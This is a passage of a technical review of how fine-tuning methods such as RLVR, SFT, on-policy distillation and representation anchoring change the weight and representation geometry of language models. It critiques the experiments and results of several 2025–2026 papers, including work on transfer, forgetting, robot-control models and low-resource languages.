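These limits apply to any small update, including one from SFT, and even an update that points straight along the principal directions can satisfy them. They therefore don't prove the claim in the paper's subtitle that RLVR "provably learns off the principals", and the evidence for steering comes from measurements instead. The limits also cover only one step, and small rotations could add up over hundreds of steps.

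The main test of steering used rotations that leave the model's function unchanged. In one layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhu and colleagues rotated the matrices that write and read the attention values. In another, they rotated these matrices and reordered the attention heads. They then trained the altered model with RLVR and compared which weights changed with those that changed when they trained the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry is the source of the bias.

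The result rules out the possibility that RLVR favours fixed positions in a matrix regardless of the weights there. But rotating a matrix changes its coordinates while preserving its singular values and the angles between its singular vectors, so an update with exactly the same effect on the model would appear in different positions. A more informative test would rotate the new update back into the original coordinates before comparing it with the old one. If the two matched, RLVR would have followed the same directions in both cases, and only the positions would have depended on the coordinates.

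Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern of small rotations and off-principal changes in a model trained with DPO, so the pattern doesn't require training on the model's own output.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, as in RL, but receives a training signal for every token, as in SFT. The signal comes from a stronger teacher model. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Zhu and colleagues' measures to all three methods, using Qwen3-8B.

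| | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Principal angles in one layer | up to more than 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Training steps | about 5,400 | 299 | 1,023 |

The SFT run is a poor comparison because its learning rate was ten times as high and it started from a different checkpoint. The distillation and RLVR runs shared a starting checkpoint, a set of problems and a learning rate. Distillation changed more weights in less than a third as many steps, so neither the learning rate nor the number of steps explains the difference. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's signal, which can push each token in its own direction, whereas RLVR gives one score to a whole answer.

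They also tracked how many directions the accumulated update used, measured by stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Stable rank rose during SFT, fell during RLVR and stayed within a narrow, low range during distillation. The 16 strongest input directions of the distillation update were already close to the final ones by the first checkpoint they measured, a pattern they call subspace locking.

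To test whether these 16 directions were enough for learning, Shen and colleagues extracted them about 20% of the way through training and removed everything else from later gradients. Distillation still reached about the same accuracy on competition mathematics, while SFT under the same restriction did worse. The directions were therefore sufficient for distillation, but another 16 might have worked as well. Training in a random subspace of the same size would test this.

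The stable rank stayed low when the researchers used only a quarter of the tokens, and also when the training answers no longer came from the current student. It changed when they mixed in the RLVR reward and weakened the teacher's signal. In these experiments, the geometry of the update depended more on the training signal than on where the text came from.

### One direction in a high-rank update

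A single direction per weight matrix may be enough to reproduce most of what RLVR adds to mathematical reasoning. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) credit this finding to Cai and colleagues (2025) in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. The method keeps only the first singular component of each matrix's update, scales it up to the Frobenius norm of the whole update, and adds it to the base model. The resulting model is almost as good at mathematical reasoning as the one trained with RLVR.

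However, the full update is not low-rank. Ye and colleagues found one large singular value followed by a long tail of smaller ones, which held almost all of the update's squared size. For example, suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and a thousand equal to 1. The tail holds 91% of the squared size. The stable rank is 11, but the effective rank, computed from each singular value's share of their sum, is 987. This gap between measures could explain why Shen and colleagues found that rank falls under RLVR while Ye and colleagues describe the rank as substantial.

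In this example, rescaling multiplies the first piece by 3.3, so the new model moves much further in that direction than RLVR did. Ye and colleagues say the piece would be too small to have an effect without rescaling. The original step therefore did not produce the gain alone, although a larger step in the same direction is enough to produce it.

Ye and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that one direction is important because the gradient from each token is a rank-one matrix. But this is also true of SFT, and an average of many rank-one matrices can have any rank, so the argument doesn't explain why one direction should dominate.

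During training, they also replaced the accumulated update with its rank-one part every ten steps. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles and Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics, the final training reward was well below that of ordinary RLVR, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They infer that the rest of the update mostly helps the model fit the training problems.

Outside mathematics, keeping only the rank-one piece usually made models worse. For a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with RLVR, the instruction-following score fell from 53.4% to 46.7%, and the score on a general knowledge test from 86.5% to 83.4%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded pieces preserve abilities other than reasoning. The amplification could also be responsible, because it pushes the base model several times further in one direction than training did. Testing the same piece at several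 strengths, with and without the rest of the update, would separate these explanations.

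## Using geometry to predict transfer and prevent forgetting

If a base model's geometry predicted the effects of fine-tuning, developers could choose a model or a dataset before paying for a training run. If changing the geometry also changed behaviour, they could train a model to keep the abilities it already has. So far, measures of the base model alone have predicted poorly, while measures that compare two tasks have done better. Attempts to control the geometry have had effects ranging from clearly useful to barely noticeable.

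### Predicting forgetting from the base model

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million weights excluding embeddings. They used 18 training recipes, which varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web pages. To measure forgetting, they tested the fine-tuned models on the kind of text used in pretraining.

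They measured the effective rank of each base model's output matrix, the average cosine between its rows, and its isotropy, using the same ratio as Rajaee and Pilehvar. They also measured the effective rank and average cosine of the last layer's representations. The table gives rank correlations between these measures and the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning, with and without controlling for the training settings.

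| Base-model measure | Code | Code, controlled | Mathematics | Mathematics, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix, effective rank | −0.59 | −0.18 | −0.63 | −0.18 |
| Output matrix, average cosine | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Output matrix, isotropy | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Representations, effective rank | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| Representations, average cosine | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.64 | −0.27 |

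Several measures predict well only when one doesn't control for how the models were trained. For code, adjusting only for model size and the amount of pretraining text brings every correlation below 0.05 in absolute value. The average cosine between representations keeps a modest correlation after the full controls, but that correlation is positive on one dataset and negative on the other. Adding any of these measures to a prediction based on size, compute and data explains at most 1.2% more of the variance.

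These correlations are with the final loss. The increase in loss, which is a closer measure of forgetting, was slightly larger for models with a higher effective rank. But the fine-tuned models finished with similar losses wherever they had started, so the increase was larger for better base models. The final losses may be similar partly because fine-tuning used learning rates of roughly 0.005 to 0.014, only 10% below those of pretraining, and updates that large could erase most differences between base models. The result might not hold for lower learning rates or larger models.

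The study also weakens the case for effective rank as a sign of a good model. Small batches and weak weight decay both lowered the effective rank of the output matrix but affected performance inconsistently. Models trained with weak weight decay had the most collapsed output matrices, yet they tended to do best on pretraining text after fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues predicted a ranking of forgetting from the base model's geometry by comparing the new facts with the particular facts at risk. An effective rank, however, describes the whole model with one number and contains no information about the fine-tuning data, so it can't show which abilities the data will disturb.

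### Why similar representations can transfer differently

Comparing two tasks' representations helps predict transfer between them, but it leaves out the prediction errors, which also determine each update. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) shows this for the output matrix. As with any weight matrix, the overlap between two examples' gradients is (a·a′) × (e·e′), where a and a′ are the examples' representations and e and e′ are their errors. Each error is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability.

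Suppose two tasks use the same questions, but the answers are "yes" or "no" in one and "true" or "false" in the other. The model computes its representation before it sees the answer, so the representations are identical and their CKA is 1. Suppose also that each task scores only its own two words and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the correct answers are "yes" and "true", the errors over the four words are

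(−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5)

The two tasks' updates have a dot product of 0, so a training step on one task leaves the other's part of the output matrix unchanged. Sweeney uses this kind of example to prove that no measure computed from representations alone can determine how similar two tasks' updates will be.

Language models normally spread probability over the whole vocabulary, so the errors overlap somewhat. If the vocabulary had only these four words, each with probability 0.25, the errors for "yes" and "true" would be (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25). The cosine between them is −1/3, which is negative because training the model to answer "yes" makes "true" less likely.

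Sweeney compares tasks by their Fisher alignment, which is the cosine between their empirical Fisher matrices. A task's empirical Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ over its examples, where g is the gradient for one example. It records the directions in which the task changes the weights. With one example per task, Fisher alignment equals the squared cosine between the two gradients, which is 1/9 for "yes" and "true".

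For the output matrix, this alignment is the product of three factors: how similar the tasks' representations are, how similar their errors are, and a correction for any link between representations and errors within each task. If the two are independent, the correction is 1.

Fisher alignment uses squared gradients, so it measures whether two tasks change the weights along the same directions but not whether those changes have the same sign. If half of a task's answers are "yes" and half are "no", swapping the two words creates a task that can have an alignment of 1 with the original, although each teaches the wrong answers for the other. High alignment therefore predicts a strong effect, which could be transfer or interference.

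### What the gradient-based measure adds

The full matrices are too large to use directly. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the error part alone would take about 61 GiB per task. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, multiplies each representation and error by lists of random +1s and −1s, multiplies the results together, and averages the product over the task's examples. Repeating this with 4,096 sets of random signs gives a 16 KB summary of each task, and the cosine between two summaries approximates the Fisher alignment.

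Sweeney tested it by trying to pick the best training data for a target task. The first experiment used 100 types of text, with 24 candidate sources for each target. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on each source to find which reduced the loss on the target most. The second experiment kept the questions fixed and changed only the answer words, so each target had five candidates with identical representations.

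| Method | Best source chosen, types of text | Best source chosen, answer words |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher alignment | 45.7% | 66.7% |
| Representations alone | 46.3% | 20% |
| Errors alone | 41.3% | 72.2% |
| Guessing | 4.2% | 20% |

On ordinary text, choosing sources with the gradient-based measure gave 98.4% of the best possible transfer, the same as choosing them by representations alone. The measure was useful when the representations were identical by design, but choosing by the errors alone worked slightly better there, by three choices out of 54.

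The second experiment also provides little evidence about whether the model learned to answer the questions, because Sweeney measured transfer by the loss over the whole vocabulary, and a model can reduce that loss a lot just by learning which two words to expect. Neither experiment measured forgetting, but the same overlap should affect it too. One could test this by computing the alignment between the fine-tuning data and each ability a developer wants to keep, then checking whether the best-aligned abilities change most.

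### Training only for parallel directions

Kulkarni and colleagues recommend changing a model's geometry directly while holding everything else constant, because correlations can't separate the effects of geometry from those of the training settings that produced it. Zeng and Wang (2026) did something close to this in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, using a task adapted from neuroscience.

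A model sees one of four nonsense words, chooses "left" or "right", and then sees the correct answer and a reward. There are two hidden contexts, which switch without warning, and every correct answer in one is wrong in the other. A model can infer from its first error after a switch that all the answers have reversed. If it does, it should respond correctly to the next word even though it hasn't yet seen that word in the new context.

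Zeng and Wang found that models did this more often when they represented a change of context in the same way regardless of response and reward. Each of the eight combinations of context, response and reward has an average representation. Subtracting the average for context 1 from the average for context 2, with response and reward fixed, gives one difference vector for each of the four combinations of response and reward. If the four vectors are parallel, the model represents the change of context in the same way in all four cases.

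They then trained models to have this structure, without training them to predict text. For each pair of difference vectors d and d′, the loss penalises

1 − cos(d, d′)

which is 0 when the vectors are parallel. The same penalty applies to the difference vectors for response and for reward. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on sequences from the task with the ordinary text-prediction loss.

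| Training | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first new word after the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
| Parallel directions only | 43.2% | 63% |
| Predicting task sequences | 76.1% | 77% |

The accuracies are easier to interpret than the share of sessions that show inference. A session counts only if its accuracy is significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, so a moderate improvement in accuracy can make many more sessions count.

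The effect depended on which layers the researchers constrained. Constraining the lower third of the network raised accuracy by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 17 points for the middle third and 21 for the upper third. These differences make it unlikely that just any extra training on the task would have done as well.

However, the loss uses information beyond geometry, because grouping the representations into eight combinations requires knowing which context is active. The model must infer the context during the test, so the loss may have helped by teaching it to represent context more clearly, with parallel directions as only part of the change. Training with a loss that separates the two contexts without making their difference vectors parallel would help distinguish these explanations. Ordinary fine-tuning was also much more effective, so the experiment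 is more useful as evidence that geometry can affect behaviour than as a training method.

### Anchoring a robot-control model

Preserving the existing geometry is a more direct way to prevent forgetting. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on models that control robots in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*. Developers usually build such models by fine-tuning a model that understands images and text to imitate recorded robot movements. The imitation loss scores only the movements, so it does not protect what the model knew about objects, colours or words.

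In plain imitation training, the model quickly lost this knowledge. After 10,000 steps, its accuracy on questions about images had fallen by 94%, and the CKA between its representations of text tokens and the original ones had fallen to 0.34. In a test on a physical robot, a model trained to pick up a green mug still reached for the green one in 90% of trials when told to pick up a pink one.

Dalal and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and run it on the same images and instructions. The anchoring loss is the average squared difference between the two models' representations, taken over every layer u, token i and coordinate j:

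anchoring loss = average of (h(u, i, j) − h₀(u, i, j))²

where h₀ comes from the frozen copy. They multiply this by 0.05 and add it to the imitation loss. The full method has a second extra loss, which trains the model to name the direction of the recorded movement ("left" or "up", for example) from the same image and instruction.

The next table gives success rates on two simulated benchmarks. The first changes the instructions, objects or positions, and the second changes factors such as lighting and camera angle.

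| Training | Changed instructions, objects or positions | Changed appearance and setup |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Original model frozen | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 55.8% | 71.3% |
| Weight decay on the LoRA weights | 62.4% | 85.6% |
| Naming directions only | 65.9% | 88.6% |
| Anchoring only | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Anchoring and naming directions | 71.9% | 90.3% |

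Anchoring alone, without the second loss, improved both scores and did better than general ways of limiting the update. These results are good causal evidence that protecting the representations helped. With both losses, CKA stayed at 0.91 and the model kept about 65% of its accuracy on image questions. On the physical robot, the model picked up the pink mug in every trial but placed it correctly in only 40%.

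The frozen model's CKA with the original is 1 by construction, yet it had the worst success rates in the table. The best geometry for the robot was therefore close to the original but not identical to it. A high CKA also does not guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities, since the model lost about a third of its accuracy on the questions while CKA stayed above 0.9.

### Spreading out low-resource languages

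Some researchers have tried to correct a model's geometry instead of preserving it. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) compared how nine models with 1 to 12 billion weights represent 30 languages. In the last layer, languages with less training text tended to have vectors that pointed in more similar directions and varied less evenly across dimensions. They called this degeneration and suspected that it limits what the models can do in those languages.

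They continued pretraining each model on each of ten African languages, with and without a penalty on degeneration. The more successful penalty was the average cosine between the last-layer vectors of different tokens in a batch:

loss = text-prediction loss + average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The other penalty was 1 minus a score for how evenly the variance spreads over the dimensions. Both penalties changed the geometry as intended. The table gives results for the first penalty on the six models where the geometry or the benchmark score changed most clearly. The benchmark scores are averages over the ten languages and three benchmarks of inference, knowledge and mathematics.

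| Model | Change in cosine, no penalty | Change in cosine, penalty | Score before | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.105 | −0.620 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.095 | −0.491 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.004 | −0.691 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.020 | −0.202 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.020 | −0.204 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
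| Gemma 3 12B | +0.054 | −0.180 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 |

The penalty improved overall scores by at most 0.4 points. Some individual scores rose more, such as from 15.6% to 16.5% on mathematics for Gemma 3 12B without worked examples, but others fell. The smallest models scored close to chance on the inference and knowledge tests, so those tests could hardly have detected an improvement.

The results without the penalty are further evidence against degeneration as the main problem. Gemma 3 12B improved most, even though its vectors became more alike. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the change in cosine and the change in score was about 0.73, while the hypothesis predicts a negative one. Model size and family probably explain much of this correlation, but models clearly didn't need a fall in cosine to learn the languages.

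The penalty may also have lowered the average cosine mostly by shifting all the vectors together. An offset shared by all the vectors raises their cosines, so removing it lowers the average without changing any distance between vectors. This would explain why the evenness score, which ignores offsets, barely changed under the cosine penalty (by at most 0.011).

Meyer and Buys note that earlier studies also disagree about whether reducing degeneration helps. Meyer and Buys tested the adapted models only on the target languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty affected how much the models forgot of other languages.

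### Restoring a score and restoring an ability

The anchoring loss probably worked better than the cosine penalty because a model has fewer ways to lower it without protecting anything useful. A model can lower an average cosine by shifting all its vectors, and Davari and colleagues could give networks almost any CKA values with little change in accuracy. The anchoring loss reaches zero only if the model reproduces every original vector at every layer for the training inputs. Later layers then receive the vectors they were trained to process. The loss also heavily penalizes rotations, which CKA ignores.

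Even so, representations can lose information while the anchoring loss stays small. In the four-point example, rotating the cloud by 90 degrees preserves all the information but gives an average squared difference of 5, while merging inputs 3 and 4 gives only 0.25. If an ability depends on a low-variance direction, the model can lose it with little increase in the anchoring loss. Anchoring also applies only to the robot's images and instructions, so representations of other inputs may still drift. Either problem could help explain why the robot model lost some of its ability to answer questions.

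The cost in learning the new task depends on whether that task needs the representations to move. Suppose the imitation loss for one coordinate is k(h − D)², where h is its distance from the original value, D is the distance that suits the new task and k is how much the task depends on it. With an anchoring penalty of λh², the total is lowest at

h = D × k/(k + λ)

If λ is 0.05, the coordinate moves 95% of the way to D when k is 1 and 2% of the way when k is 0.001. A weak anchor can therefore prevent most of the drift that the task doesn't need while allowing most of the change that it does. But if the task strongly favours moving a coordinate that an old ability also uses, the model will lose some of that ability or some of its improvement on the new task.

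This fits the robot results, in which anchoring and naming directions together did at least as well as plain imitation on all four sets of familiar tasks. The full method took 28% longer per training step and needed 0.7 GB of extra memory, which is a small increase compared with mixing in general image-and-text data. Anchoring could limit learning more on tasks that need larger changes to the representations. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train with several anchor strengths and compare how much of the old ability each model keeps at the same level of success on the new task. They could include Kaplan and colleagues' output penalty in the same comparison, since it allows the representations to change as long as the model's answers stay the same.
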